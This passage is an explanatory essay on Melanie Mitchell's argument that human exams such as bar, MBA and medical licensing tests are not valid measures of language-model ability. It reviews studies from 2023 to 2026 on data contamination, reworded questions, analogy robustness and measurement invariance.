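# Melanie Mitchell's argument that human exams are not valid tests of AI ability

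## The 2023 exam results and Mitchell's reply

In the winter of 2022–23, several groups of academics gave exams written for human students to ChatGPT, which OpenAI had released in November 2022. The chatbot passed a business-school final and four law-school finals, and came close to passing the American medical licensing exam. The results got a lot of press. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute who has worked on AI and human cognition for four decades, replied in February 2023 with an essay titled *Did ChatGPT Really Pass Graduate-Level Exams?* Over the following months, in interviews and in the journal *Science*, she argued that an exam measures a person's ability only because we can safely assume certain things about people, and that nobody had shown those assumptions to be true of a language model.

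A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, learns from an enormous body of text to predict the next word. In an example from Choi, Hickman and colleagues' *ChatGPT Goes to Law School*, a model given the words "I walked to the" might assign "park" a probability of 5% and "store" 4%. It can write an essay of any length by picking a word, adding it to the text and predicting again.

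Mitchell's claim is about evidence: exam scores are a poor guide to what a model can do. That is different from saying that the model can't do it, and a reader can accept her claim while thinking the models very capable indeed. The question has also outlived the models that raised it. On Spain's January 2026 exams for entry to specialist training in medicine, nursing, psychology and pharmacy, the best model setup that García-Hidalgo and Campos Pavón (2026) tested in *Construct Validity of Frontier Large Language Models* got 94.8% of the questions right, and the two researchers still warned against treating such a score as equivalent to a person's. Mitchell was still discussing how to measure machine cognition in August 2026, in Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?*

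### The exams

The business-school result came from Christian Terwiesch, who teaches operations management at Wharton, the University of Pennsylvania's business school. In *Would Chat GPT3 Get a Wharton MBA?* (2023), he reported how ChatGPT did on his course's final exam. The first question was to find the bottleneck in a seven-step iron-ore process, meaning the step that limits how fast the whole plant can run. He pasted the question in unedited, according to Poets&Quants' *ChatGPT Just Passed This Wharton Professor's Final Exam*, and gave the answer an A+. ChatGPT got another A+ on a second question, about inventory. His grade for the whole exam, which had five questions according to Knowledge at Wharton, was a B to B-.

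*Would Chat GPT Get a Wharton MBA?*, a summary from Wharton's Mack Institute, lists ChatGPT's errors in sixth-grade arithmetic, some of them enormous, and its failures on standard problems with several products or unpredictable demand. The arithmetic errors were strange because a professor who reads a superb explanation of a bottleneck can normally assume that its author can divide. ChatGPT was very good at correcting itself when Terwiesch gave it a hint. Five questions is also a small sample, and Terwiesch knew that ChatGPT had written the answers he was grading.

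The law professors were more careful. One of the four produced all the answers, using a uniform set of prompts. The other three then graded the essay exams blind, shuffled in with those of real students at the University of Minnesota. (The tax exam was entirely multiple choice, so it didn't need blind grading.) There were 95 multiple-choice questions and 12 essay questions across four courses, with these results:

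| Course | Multiple choice | Grade | Class rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constitutional Law | 21 of 25 | B | 36th of 40 |
| Employee Benefits | essays only | B- | 18th of 19 |
| Taxation | 24 of 60 | C- | 66th of 67 |
| Torts | 6 of 10 | C- | 75th of 75 |

The grades average a C+, which would earn a student credit towards the degree but also put them on academic probation. The classmates were strong, though, since 99% of the school's 2022 graduates passed the bar exam on their first attempt.

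Choi and colleagues found that ChatGPT's essays summarised legal doctrine accurately, even in a technical subject like employee benefits. But it clearly identified only one of five issues in a constitutional-law issue-spotting question, and it often stated the right rule without working out how it applied to the facts. On tax questions that needed mathematics, it did no better than chance, answering 8 of 29 correctly. So a demanding essay exam with blind graders can sometimes distinguish knowing the law from applying it, which counts a little against dismissing all exams as tests of machines.

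The medical result was the least certain of the "passes". Kung, Cheatham and colleagues (2023), in *Performance of ChatGPT on USMLE*, reported that ChatGPT performed "at or near the passing threshold" on all three parts of the United States Medical Licensing Exam, with no specialised training. Its scores ranged from 52.4% to 75% against a pass mark of about 60%, according to the Science Media Centre's *AI that can (almost) pass a medical licensing exam*, so some fell short. ChatGPT also did not sit the real exam. The team used 119, 102 and 122 freely accessible questions for the three parts, according to *In-depth analysis of ChatGPT's performance based on specific signaling words and phrases*, and some of these may have been in the internet text used to train the model.

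By late January, Semafor was keeping a running list of these results, *Here are all the academic exams ChatGPT has passed (and failed)*, which included a score of 50.3% on a practice test for the bar exam. *ChatGPT Participates in a Computer Science Exam* (2023) objected that evaluations on university exams, apart from the Minnesota study, had given the model only questions that might suit it, for instance by leaving out those with images. It added that graders often knew which answers came from the model. Citing Mitchell, it concluded that there was still little systematic evidence.

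All of this concerned GPT-3.5, the model then behind ChatGPT. In March 2023 OpenAI released GPT-4 and reported far better scores, including a simulated bar exam score "around the top 10% of test takers" (quoted in Fast Company Middle East, *Did OpenAI's GPT-4 really pass the bar exam?*). GPT-3.5 had placed around the 10th percentile, according to the New York State Bar Association article *Why ChatGPT-4's Score on the Bar Exam May Not Be So Impressive*. Researchers have since disputed GPT-4's percentile, but its result was clearly more than a narrow pass. GPT-4 also scored highly on the Graduate Record Exam, used for graduate admissions at American universities, and on several Advanced Placement tests, which high-school students take for college credit.

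Mitchell (2023), in *How do we know how smart AI systems are?*, granted that this was impressive and would be extraordinary in a human. In an interview at the end of March for The Jim Rutt Show (*Transcript of Currents 088*), she said that her worries about the earlier model's exam results still applied to the new one. She added that outsiders couldn't check OpenAI's results because they had no access to the model it had tested or to the exact test material. GPT-4's results ruled out one easy reply to the winter's headlines, that the scores weren't very good, but Mitchell's objection doesn't depend on low scores.

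### What an exam does for people

Bar examiners ask a candidate a sample of questions and infer from the answers that the candidate could handle many others, because they can't watch someone practise law for ten years before deciding whether to license them.

Psychologists who study testing use the word "construct" for the general ability a test is meant to measure, such as legal reasoning for the bar exam. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures that ability in the population that takes it. Predictive validity is the degree to which a score forecasts later performance on something else, such as professional work. A licensing exam needs some of both, because the public wants to know that a new doctor understands medicine and will treat patients well.

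The words "in the population that takes it" matter most for Mitchell's argument, as an exchange in the Rutt interview shows. Rutt, the host, had given ChatGPT a vocabulary test in which the taker picks the two most similar words out of five. It got 38 of 45 questions right, for an IQ of 119. Mitchell replied that a vocabulary test is useful with people because their vocabulary correlates with more general intelligence. One would have to find out whether the same is true of a language model, and she guessed that it probably isn't. Learning from huge amounts of text is a very good way to pick up vocabulary, whether or not it also produces general intelligence.

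Exams also depend on knowledge they don't test. Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, gave VentureBeat the example of a biology test. No examiner asks whether an individual animal is born, lives for a while and dies, because every student knows it, and possibly no question requires knowing it. Yet anyone running a biology lab or a barnyard needs to know it. The omission is harmless for human candidates, but a machine could in principle have the tested knowledge, lack the rest, and get the same score.

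Researchers had raised similar concerns about AI tests before ChatGPT existed. In *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, Raji, Bender and colleagues argued that researchers were treating a few popular benchmarks (standard sets of test problems for comparing AI systems) as measures of general ability, even though any such set is finite and specific. They described this as a failure of construct validity. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of 445 language-model benchmarks, similarly advises researchers to define what they want to measure and then measure only that. Mitchell argues that professional exams don't resolve these concerns, even though they are carefully designed and widely trusted, because experts designed them for people.

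### From Aristo to ChatGPT

Mitchell had made a version of this objection once before. In September 2019 the Allen Institute for AI (AI2), a research institute in Seattle, announced that its program Aristo could score over 90% on an eighth-grade multiple-choice science exam. The newsletter announcing the result (AI2, 2019) linked to a *New York Times* article that called it a breakthrough. GeekWire reported that Aristo scored 91.6% on the eighth-grade test, up from roughly 60% in 2016, and 83.5% on the twelfth-grade test. The questions came from the New York Regents exams, excluding any that used a diagram or needed a written answer. Aristo worked partly by matching phrases, such as "faster" and "more rapidly". Its developers called the result "only a step on the long road".

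Mitchell replied that month in *Wired*, in an article headlined "AI Can Pass Standardized Tests—But It Would Fail Preschool". She argued that a program may pass an eighth-grade science exam without the knowledge of the world that pupils acquire as small children.

Her essay of February 2023 returns to the Aristo episode, and the parallel holds up to a point. In both cases a machine got a grade, and the public interpreted it as it would a child's or a student's. But Aristo was built for the purpose and picked from listed options, while ChatGPT wrote essays on subjects it hadn't been specifically built for, and law professors who didn't know it had written them gave it a B. To work against ChatGPT, the old objection had to rest on assumptions about the test-taker that are built into exams, rather than on the test being multiple choice or the program being limited to one task.

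### The argument

Set out in steps, with the wording tightened, the argument that Mitchell makes in *Science* and in her interviews goes like this:

1. An exam score supports a conclusion about wider ability only if certain assumptions about the test-taker are true.
2. For people those assumptions are reasonable. They include that the candidate hasn't memorised a vast store of text related to the questions, and that someone who answers a question correctly could also answer a similar question on the same concept.
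3. Nobody has established these assumptions for language models.
4. So a pass does not by itself show that a model has the ability that the same pass would indicate in a person.

The first premise is hard to deny. If a candidate has stolen the answer key, everyone agrees that her score is no evidence of her ability, even though the exam hasn't changed.

The second premise is only partly true. Students cram, work through past papers and pay for coaching, and many forget the material by summer. Mitchell acknowledged in the Rutt interview that extrapolating from human scores is imperfect. The premise holds as far as it does because human memory is limited. A law student can memorise a few hundred pages but not every law-school answer on the internet, so past a certain point the easiest way for her to pass is to learn some law.

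Most of the disagreement is over the third premise. Mitchell told VentureBeat that language models have in some sense memorised huge parts of the web in compressed form, and that they can answer an exam question by finding and adapting the most similar patterns of reasoning, which sometimes works. Her evidence included signs that GPT-4 had already seen some of its test problems, and a reworded version of one of Terwiesch's A+ questions that ChatGPT got badly wrong. She also pointed to shortcuts, which are unintended regularities in a test that let a system find right answers without the ability the test is meant to measure.

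The premise is only that the assumptions are "not established", which is a weaker claim than that they are false. In *Science*, Mitchell wrote that they "are not yet appropriate for AI systems", which allows that they may become appropriate for later models. A defender of exam scores therefore only has to supply the missing evidence, for instance by showing that a model that passes an exam also passes new variants of it.

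Mitchell's argument about exams doesn't show that ChatGPT lacked the abilities in question, or that no language model could ever have them. On whether such models could ever reason like humans, she told VentureBeat, "I don't know whether this is true or not". She does sometimes make claims about the models themselves, as in the Rutt interview, where she said that these systems don't reason or understand the world as we do. That may have been right about GPT-4, but the argument about exams doesn't prove it or depend on it.

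### How much a pass is worth

Some arithmetic shows how a score can lose its value as evidence while staying just as high. The numbers here are invented.

Suppose 1,000 people sit an exam, and half of them have the skill it is meant to test. If 90% of the skilled people pass, along with 10% of the unskilled through luck or cramming, then 450 skilled and 50 unskilled people pass. Of the 500 who pass, 450 have the skill, so someone who passes is 90% likely to have it.

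If 80% of the unskilled pass by recalling similar questions, the skilled still produce 450 passes, but the unskilled produce 400. A pass is then almost no evidence of the skill, because it raises the probability only from 50% to about 53% (450/850).

In general, write *p* for the probability of skill before the exam, *a* for the pass rate among the skilled and *b* for the pass rate among the unskilled. Then

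P(skill, given a pass) = *pa* / (*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*)

and what counts is the ratio of *a* to *b*. In the first case it is 9, and in the second it is 1.125. With a single model there is no crowd of candidates, so *p* has to stand for how likely we thought the ability was to begin with, and *b* for how likely a model without the ability would be to pass anyway.

The formula also shows that a pass cannot lower the probability that the model has the skill as long as *b* is below *a*. Even in the bad case, the pass raised it slightly. Someone can therefore agree with Mitchell about the exam and still be confident, because of other evidence, that the model has the skill. For example, if good work on real cases had already made the skill 90% likely, the nearly worthless pass would raise that to about 91%.

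Failing also becomes weaker evidence that a candidate lacks skill. A candidate who fails has a 10% chance of being skilled in the first case and a 33% chance in the second, because few unskilled candidates fail in the second case.

None of the 2023 exam studies measured *b*. Examiners have a rough idea of it for human candidates, from long experience with people who pass and then turn out to be bad at the job. They had no such experience with ChatGPT, so the only way to estimate *b* was to find out how much of its performance came from having read something similar.

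## Memorised questions and reworded questions

Researchers can check whether an exam's questions were in a language model's training data, and whether the model also answers similar questions correctly. Much of the best-known evidence concerns models from 2023 that are now outdated. It explains why Mitchell was worried, but newer studies are more useful for interpreting scores today.

### Had GPT-4 seen the questions?

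Data contamination is the presence of test questions, or close variants of them, in a model's training text. OpenAI tried to measure it for GPT-4's exams. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor quoted OpenAI's description of the check in AI Snake Oil's *GPT-4 and professional benchmarks*, and it worked like this:

1. Delete all spaces and symbols from the test questions and the training text, leaving only letters and numbers.
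2. Pick three strings of 50 characters at random from each question. If the question is shorter than that, use all of it.
3. Search the training text for those strings. If any of them appears there exactly, count the question as contaminated.
4. Throw out the contaminated questions and work out the score again on the rest.

Suppose a question begins "Maria buys 12 crates of apples at 7 dollars each and sells them". With the spaces removed, its first 50 characters are "Mariabuys12cratesofapplesat7dollarseachandsellsthe". If the training text contains the same problem with Ahmed buying 15 crates at 9 dollars, the search won't find that string. All 50 characters, about ten words, have to match, so the search misses any rewrite that changes a name or a number every ten words or so. A model that had read the worked solution would only need to swap in the new numbers to answer the question.

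Narayanan and Kapoor called the method "superficial and sloppy". They suggested measuring the distance between embeddings instead. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. They pointed out that someone would then have to decide how similar is too similar, which has no objective answer.

The best evidence that GPT-4 had memorised test material came from Codeforces, a website that runs programming contests. Horace He noticed that GPT-4 solved 10 out of 10 easy problems from before 2021 and 0 out of 10 recent ones. Its training text ended in September 2021. If a problem's age made no difference, the chance that the ten problems it solved would all be old ones was 1 in 184,756.

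The newer problems might just have been harder, so Narayanan and Kapoor tried problems from different points in 2021. GPT-4 regularly solved easy problems from before 5 September but none from after 12 September. The contests probably didn't get that much harder in a week. GPT-4 also had no internet access, but when they gave it only the title of a problem, it produced a link to the contest the problem came from, with the round number off by one.

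A model could solve old Codeforces problems largely by recall, so a high score on them was nearly worthless as evidence of programming skill. But recall hadn't inflated OpenAI's published Codeforces result, because OpenAI had used recent problems, on which GPT-4 did very badly. For the other exams, Narayanan and Kapoor knew of no clean way to sort the questions by date. They thought contamination likely but couldn't demonstrate it.

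### Questions that were probably new

GPT-4's most famous result, its bar exam score, may have been one of those least affected by memorisation. In a footnote to the AI Snake Oil post, Narayanan and Kapoor noted that OpenAI had worked with collaborators at Casetext, a legal-technology company, and Stanford's CodeX centre, which implied that GPT-4 had been tested on a new exam. OpenAI gave few details, so this is only an inference, but it came from critics of OpenAI, who had no motive to make it.

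They also added an update about medicine. Researchers at Microsoft and OpenAI had tested GPT-4 on licensing questions behind a paywall, which were less likely to be in the training text. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) reports that GPT-4 scored 83% on Step 1 and 85% on Step 2 of the official self-assessment for the American medical licensing exam, without seeing any worked examples. GPT-3.5 scored 50% and 48%. People who pay for questions sometimes post them, but the paywall still makes simple recall a less plausible explanation for GPT-4's scores.

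In *Can ChatGPT-4o Really Pass Medical Science Exams?*, Newton, Summers and colleagues (2025) at Swansea University's medical school tested GPT-4o, a model that OpenAI released in May 2024, on reworded exam questions. Three members of the team each rewrote every question in a public sample paper for the UK medical licensing exam. They were told to change as much of each question as possible except what it tested. GPT-4o got 94% on the original paper (93% in the study's table) and 93%, 91% and 95% on the three rewrites. On a sample of 27 American questions, about half of them with pictures, it got 20 right in the original wording and 23, 19 and 23 in the rewrites.

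Newton and colleagues then wrote 62 questions that weren't based on any existing ones, and GPT-4o answered 60 correctly. If it had been relying on memorised questions, its score should have fallen. No students sat the new questions for comparison, so they might have been easier than the real exam, but that can't explain GPT-4o's results on the rewritten questions.

The same study did find one failure, using 14 pairs of questions. Both questions in a pair tested the same knowledge, but one gave the possible answers in words and the other gave them as letters labelling parts of a picture. GPT-4o got 13 of the 14 right in words and 2 right from the labelled pictures. It could describe where the pons is in the brain, but it couldn't pick out the letter pointing to it. The problem seems to be with reading labels on images rather than with anatomy.

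Later models have done better with pictures, although no one in these studies repeated that exact test. *Textbook-level medical knowledge in large language models* tested four models on the Japanese national medical exams of 2019 and 2025. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 96.1% on the questions with images and 97.6% on the rest, not a significant difference. GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Grok-4 did significantly worse on the questions with images. Overall, the four scored between 95.6% and 97.2% on 793 questions. The 2025 exam had had little time to circulate before the companies trained these models. The lowest scorer made only about 35 mistakes across both years, so if about half of the questions came from the 2025 exam, it must have got at least 91% on that exam.

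### Approximate retrieval

A model can answer a new question by piecing together an answer from similar questions and answers in its training text. Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, calls this "approximate retrieval". Mitchell adopted the term in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, an essay based on her keynote lecture at NeurIPS 2025, a large AI conference. She lists it separately from data contamination because it can happen even if the model has never read the question.

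In her interview for The Jim Rutt Show, Mitchell noted that organisations such as the College Board, which sets the Advanced Placement tests, write new questions every year but keep them similar to the old ones. Newton and colleagues likewise thought that a question about a core medical principle can be phrased in only a limited number of ways. A model could therefore do well on their 62 new questions by adapting old ones.

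A model that answers by approximate retrieval adapts answers it has seen to similar questions. If "similar" is defined loosely enough, students do this too, since they learn from worked examples and adapt them. If a model can adapt old answers to almost any new question on the syllabus, its success on the exam does carry over to similar questions, which is one of the things an examiner wants to know. Approximate retrieval becomes a serious objection when it fails where a person's understanding wouldn't. One way to look for such failures is to keep the concept and change the story around it. Another is to keep the familiar wording but change which answer is right, so that a model relying on resemblance gets it wrong.

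### The rewritten MBA question

Mitchell took one of the questions on which ChatGPT had earned an A+ in Terwiesch's Wharton exam and wrote a new one that tested the same concept in a different scenario. She reported in *Science* that ChatGPT's response was "incoherent".

This is a good experiment, but it involved only one question and one model. Terwiesch's hints had shown that ChatGPT could sometimes correct a bad first answer. Narayanan and Kapoor cited Mitchell's example as a sign of memorisation and said that a more elaborate version would be valuable. A reader commented under the AI Snake Oil post that GPT-4 had answered Mitchell's variant correctly every time in brief experiments. GPT-4's training text ended more than a year before Mitchell wrote the variant, so the model probably didn't get the answer directly from that text.

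The reader's test was informal and also covered only one question. By contrast, GPT-4 "failed badly" when Mitchell gave it a variant of a physical reasoning test. Microsoft researchers had offered the original test as evidence that GPT-4 had a form of general intelligence. Neither anecdote shows how often a model that answers a question correctly can also answer a reworded version.

### Shuffled alphabets

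Mitchell's larger experiment used puzzles instead of exam questions. In 2023 the psychologists Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu reported that GPT-3 matched or beat people on several kinds of analogy problem. In one kind, *a b c d* changes to *a b c e*, and the solver has to change *i j k l* in the same way. Most people answer *i j k m*. In *Response*, Hodel and West (2023) objected that GPT-3 might be repeating its training data, and tested it with a made-up alphabet.

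Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, did this on a larger scale and with more kinds of puzzle. They shuffled between 2 and 20 letters of the alphabet, or replaced the letters with symbols, and showed solvers the new order. If *b* and *u* trade places, for example, the puzzle above begins with *a u c d* changing to *a u c e*. The underlying idea is the same, but a solver can't rely on having seen *a b c d* thousands of times.

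On the simplest problems, averaged over all the alphabets, people got 75% right, GPT-3 49%, GPT-4 45% and GPT-3.5 35%. People's scores stayed roughly level as the alphabets got stranger, while the models' scores fell. On the hardest problems, people got only 26% right and GPT-4 just under 20%, so the contrast was much weaker.

Their second kind of puzzle was a three-by-three grid of digits with one cell blank. In the original version the blank is always at the bottom right. Lewis and Mitchell moved it in one variant and replaced the digits with symbols in another:

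| | Original grid | Blank moved | Symbols instead of digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 71.5% | 77.1% | 70.4% |
| GPT-3.5 | 81.3% | 48.0% | 79.0% |
| GPT-4 | 81.0% | 47.7% | 79.2% |

Judging by the original scores alone, GPT-4 was better than people at this kind of reasoning. When the blank was moved, GPT-4 scored lower than people, even though people found the new version no harder. The symbols made almost no difference to the scores of people or models, so it would be wrong to assume that every unfamiliar change will lower a model's score.

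Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024), in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, had already replied to Hodel and West and to an earlier version of the alphabet experiment. They argued that a shuffled alphabet tests more than analogy. The solver also has to count precisely to work out each letter's position in an unfamiliar list, and language models were known to be bad at counting. Psychologists call this an auxiliary task demand, which is something a test requires besides the ability it is supposed to measure. For example, a child may fail a reasoning test because they can't yet follow the instructions.

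To check, Webb and colleagues gave the problems to a version of GPT-4 that could write and run code. Without being told to, it wrote code to look up the letters' positions, and then did about as well as people. Plain GPT-4 did significantly worse. GPT-4 had followed a different but valid rule in 46% of its errors, compared with 39% of people's errors in Lewis and Mitchell's data.

The reply is persuasive about the alphabets, though the comparison had a flaw. Webb and colleagues told plain GPT-4 to give only its answer, while the version with code usually wrote out its reasoning at length, so the improvement might have come partly from the reasoning rather than the counting. Either explanation weakens the claim that GPT-4 could only solve familiar analogies. But counting is a less obvious explanation for the grid results. When Lewis and Mitchell asked GPT-4 where the blank was, it answered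 correctly all nine times, yet it still did far worse when the blank moved.

Lewis and Mitchell deliberately left out reasoning models, which companies train to write out long working before they answer. In the Santa Fe Institute's *Study* (2025), a news release about the research, Mitchell said of models that do well on particular tasks, "If you poke them more, they don't hold up." That was a fair description of GPT-4 under these conditions, but it doesn't necessarily apply to reasoning models.

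### Taking away the right answer

Researchers have since altered medical exam questions by replacing the correct option with "None of the other answers". The change is designed so that candidates who go by what looks familiar will pick a wrong option, while those who work out the answer will see that it's missing.

Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, did this with 100 questions in the style of the American licensing exam. A clinician confirmed that the new option was right in 68 of them, and the team tested six models on those. Two were reasoning models: DeepSeek-R1 went from 63 right answers to 57, and OpenAI's o3-mini from 65 to 54. Llama 3.3 70B, which is not a reasoning model, fell from 55 to 29, and the other three each got between 18 and 25 fewer right. The exact sizes of these drops are uncertain with only 68 questions, but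 the reasoning models' scores clearly fell less.

Bedi and colleagues were too quick to take any drop as a sign of pattern matching. "None of the other answers" is an odd option, and anyone who has sat many exams may have learned to distrust it. Salido, Gonzalo and Marco (2025), in *None of the Others*, made the same substitution in general-knowledge and university-entrance questions, and found that some models did worse than random guessing. Ignorance alone wouldn't explain that, because a model that knew nothing could still guess. Salido and colleagues suggested that the models had probably learned that this option is rarely right.

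People may have a similar habit. *None of the Above, Less of the Right* (2025) reports that scores fell from about 63% to 28.5% when "None of the above" became the correct answer, and its subtitle refers to "parallel patterns between humans and LLMs". Robustness means coping with changes that wouldn't trouble a person, so a test of it needs people as well as models. Lewis and Mitchell tested both, while Bedi and colleagues tested only models.

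The same problem affects a much bigger study from Poland. Lasik, Pokrywka and colleagues (2026), in *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams*, altered about 26,000 questions and tested 21 models. The best model, Qwen3.5-122B, scored 28 percentage points lower on the altered English questions and 31 points lower on the Polish ones. One alteration was to substitute "None of the answers is correct". Another was to take questions that had offered combinations such as "1, 3 and 4" and ask the model to list every true statement, with no credit for a partly correct list. With five statements there are 31 possible lists, compared with five options on the original exam. That is harder for anybody, and without doctors' scores on the altered test we can't tell how much of the drop is specific to machines.

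One small medical model, MediPhi, scored higher on the altered Polish questions than on the originals. Lasik and colleagues traced this to a bias towards choosing "None of the answers is correct", which became a new shortcut in a test designed to block shortcuts.

The team also checked for contamination, using a method that estimates whether a model has seen particular questions. The estimates were low. If the models had memorised the older exams, the estimates should have been lower for the 2026 exam than for those of 2015 and 2020, but they weren't. The loss of memorised questions therefore didn't seem to be what was lowering the scores, though the team didn't test the leading commercial models.

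### How much memory still matters

The newest of these studies, Nananukul and Kejriwal's *From Small to Large* (2026), includes more recent commercial models and separates memory from format better than the others. It tested GPT-5.6 Luna, released in July 2026, and 13 other models on public medical questions. It showed each model only the answer options and asked it to write the question that went with them. A model that can reproduce a specific patient's case from four possible diagnoses has quite likely seen that case before.

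The best models rebuilt about a quarter of the questions, and the models that rebuilt the most also had the highest exam scores. This correlation doesn't establish that memorisation raised the scores, because a strong model may also be better at guessing a question from a distinctive set of options. Comparing each model's accuracy on the questions it could and couldn't rebuild is more informative. On average, accuracy was 7.4 percentage points higher on the questions a model could rebuild. For a model that can rebuild a quarter of the questions, removing an advantage of that size would lower its total score by less than two points.

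This estimate is rough, because a model may have seen a question without being able to rebuild it, and easy questions may be easier both to answer and to rebuild. Still, for every model, the largest group of questions was those it answered correctly but couldn't rebuild. When a larger model beat a smaller model from the same family on a question, it was also less likely than usual to be able to rebuild that question. So memorised questions are a poor explanation for most of these scores.

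Removing the answer options reduced accuracy far more, from an average of 82.3% to 50.9%. Blind guessing among four options can explain only about 6 of those 31 points, since a model that knew 76.4% of the answers and guessed the rest would score 82.3%. GPT-5.6 Luna did best without the options, but the paper's figures imply that its accuracy still fell from about 90% to about 66%.

Some of this is surely due to the test. Some exam questions ask for the best of the listed options, and without the list a sensible doctor might give a different answer and be marked wrong. Lasik and colleagues reduced this problem by using only questions that make sense without their options, and their best model still scored just 63%. Recognising a right answer is also easier than producing one, for people as well as models.

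On medical exams, the sensitivity to rewording that Mitchell found in ChatGPT had therefore largely disappeared by the time of GPT-4o, and verbatim memory explains little of newer models' scores. Removing the correct option also affects reasoning models less, though it still lowered their scores in 2025. The large drop that remains in 2026 comes from removing all the options. None of these studies tested the strongest models available at the end of the year, and none gave doctors the questions without options, so it isn't known how much human candidates' scores would also fall.

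## Whether an exam measures the same thing in a machine

A model's exam score could mean something different from the same score in a person, even if every question is new and the model answers correctly however the examiner words it. This is because examiners test only part of what a professional needs and assume a human candidate has the rest.

Examiners leave out questions that any human candidate could answer. Ernest Davis's example is a biology exam, on which nobody asks whether animals are born and die. Any current chatbot can say that animals die, so that omission is harmless, but nobody has a list of everything else examiners leave out, because they never needed one for human candidates. GPT-4o showed a real gap of this kind when it failed to find labels on pictures of things it could describe. A student who can describe where part of the brain is can almost certainly find its label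 on a diagram, so an examiner who has asked for the description has little reason to test the labelling too.

### Bad tests and good tests

Mitchell's NeurIPS essay, *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, distinguishes two faults in tests. The first is a lack of construct validity, which can occur whoever takes the test. For instance, a maths test with wordy questions may mostly measure reading. The second is reliance on what Mitchell calls anthropomorphic assumptions, which examiners can safely make about people but which may be false of a machine. Her examples of tests that may work reasonably well for people but have this second fault are IQ tests, the SAT (an American university admissions test) and medical licensing exams.

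The two faults overlap, since a test that works only for people lacks construct validity for machines. However, examiners can fix the wordy maths test by rewriting it. If the problem is an assumption about the test-taker, better questions may not help, and somebody has to find out whether the assumption is true of the model.

In *Jagged Intelligence* (The Yale Review, 2026), Mitchell again uses memorisation as her example of such an assumption. She also makes the stronger claim that one skill often predicts similar skills in people but not in AI. This claim is about the models themselves, and researchers can check it.

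### Calibrating a test

Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests*, state the objection in terms of psychological testing. They compare giving a language model a human test to strapping a heart-rate monitor to a robot arm. The monitor may display a number, but a reading of zero would not mean that the robot is dead.

Test developers write questions, try them on a sample of the people they want to test, and use the answers to estimate how strongly each question reflects the ability being tested. They then drop or rewrite the bad questions. This shows how the test works in that population. Nobody would use the SAT to assess young children, and Sühr and colleagues argue that the developers' work doesn't apply to language models either, unless someone repeats it on those models.

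What has to carry over is measurement invariance. A test has it if people of equal ability have equal chances on each question, whatever group they belong to. For a question with a right answer, that means

P(right answer, given ability and group) = P(right answer, given ability)

Suppose native English speakers and recent immigrants take a maths test, and one question uses difficult English. If immigrants get that question wrong more often than native speakers who are equally good at maths, the question isn't invariant, because it partly measures English. The two groups can still have different average scores on an invariant test, since one group may know more maths.

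Sühr and colleagues checked one question from a personality test, which asks people whether they are inventive. Psychologists use it to measure open-mindedness. They often assume that

answer = constant + loading × trait + noise

where the loading says how strongly the answer reflects the trait. Among 470 people the loading was 0.60, so open-mindedness explained 36% (0.60²) of the variation in answers. When Sühr and colleagues put the test to GPT-4 100 times, they got a loading of 0.25, which explains about 6%.

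This is weak evidence about exams. The variation among the 470 people reflected differences between individuals, whereas GPT-4's answers varied only because the model picks its words partly at random. A model with a perfectly stable personality would give the same answer every time, leaving no variation to explain. GPT-4 did that on 18 questions, which the team had to leave out. Sühr and colleagues admit that treating one model as a population is disputable, but their general point doesn't depend on this experiment. Anyone who wants to interpret a model's score like a person's has to show that the test works the same way for both.

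### Students and chatbots on the same exams

In *Identifying Items on Which Humans and Chatbots Diverge Using Differential Item Functioning*, Zeinfeld, Strugatski and colleagues ran something close to this check on two real exams. One was a 22-question chemistry test that 931 high-school students had taken. The other was the 40-question mathematical section of a university entrance exam, which over 4,800 people had taken. Six chatbots, from GPT-4o to GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, each took both tests 20 times.

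For each question, the team compared students and chatbots who had done equally well on the rest of the test. The more selective of their two methods flagged 10 of the 22 chemistry questions and 10 of the 40 entrance-exam questions as working differently for chatbots. Overall, students got about 71% of the chemistry test right and chatbots about 76%, so the totals look alike. These are four of the flagged questions:

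| Chemistry question | Students | Chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 92% | 48% |
| 16 | 43% | 92% |
| 17 | 48% | 98% |
| 22 | 66% | 24% |

A teacher who hears that a student got 76% on an exam can guess roughly which questions the student missed, but the same guess about a chatbot would often be wrong.

The study has limits. Twenty runs of one chatbot are much more alike than twenty students, and half the chatbots were old versions. Both tests also included pictures, so some of the flagged questions may have tested the ability to read images more than knowledge of chemistry. A newer physics study, *Performance and failure modes of AI chatbots on a novel concept inventory* (Tufino, 2026), makes this more plausible. Recent chatbots took a new 21-question test, and GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro scored close to zero on a few questions, mostly because they misread the images rather than because they didn't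 know the physics. They also tended to repeat the same wrong answer, while students' wrong answers varied more.

Models and people also differ over which written questions are hard, so pictures can't be the whole explanation. In *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked more than 20 models to estimate the difficulty of questions from medical, English and university admissions tests, leaving out SAT questions that needed a figure. The average correlation between the estimates and the difficulty for real students was only 0.28, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. The models' own difficulty in answering the questions matched the students' even less well, and many questions that people found hard were trivial for the models.

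On the other side, Liu, Bhandari and Pardos (2024) found in *Leveraging LLM-Respondents for Item Evaluation* that estimates of the statistical properties of college algebra questions based on GPT-3.5's answers correlated above 0.8 with estimates based on students' answers. Invariance may therefore come close to holding for algebra and still fail for medicine, so researchers need to check it separately in each subject.

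### Does one skill predict another?

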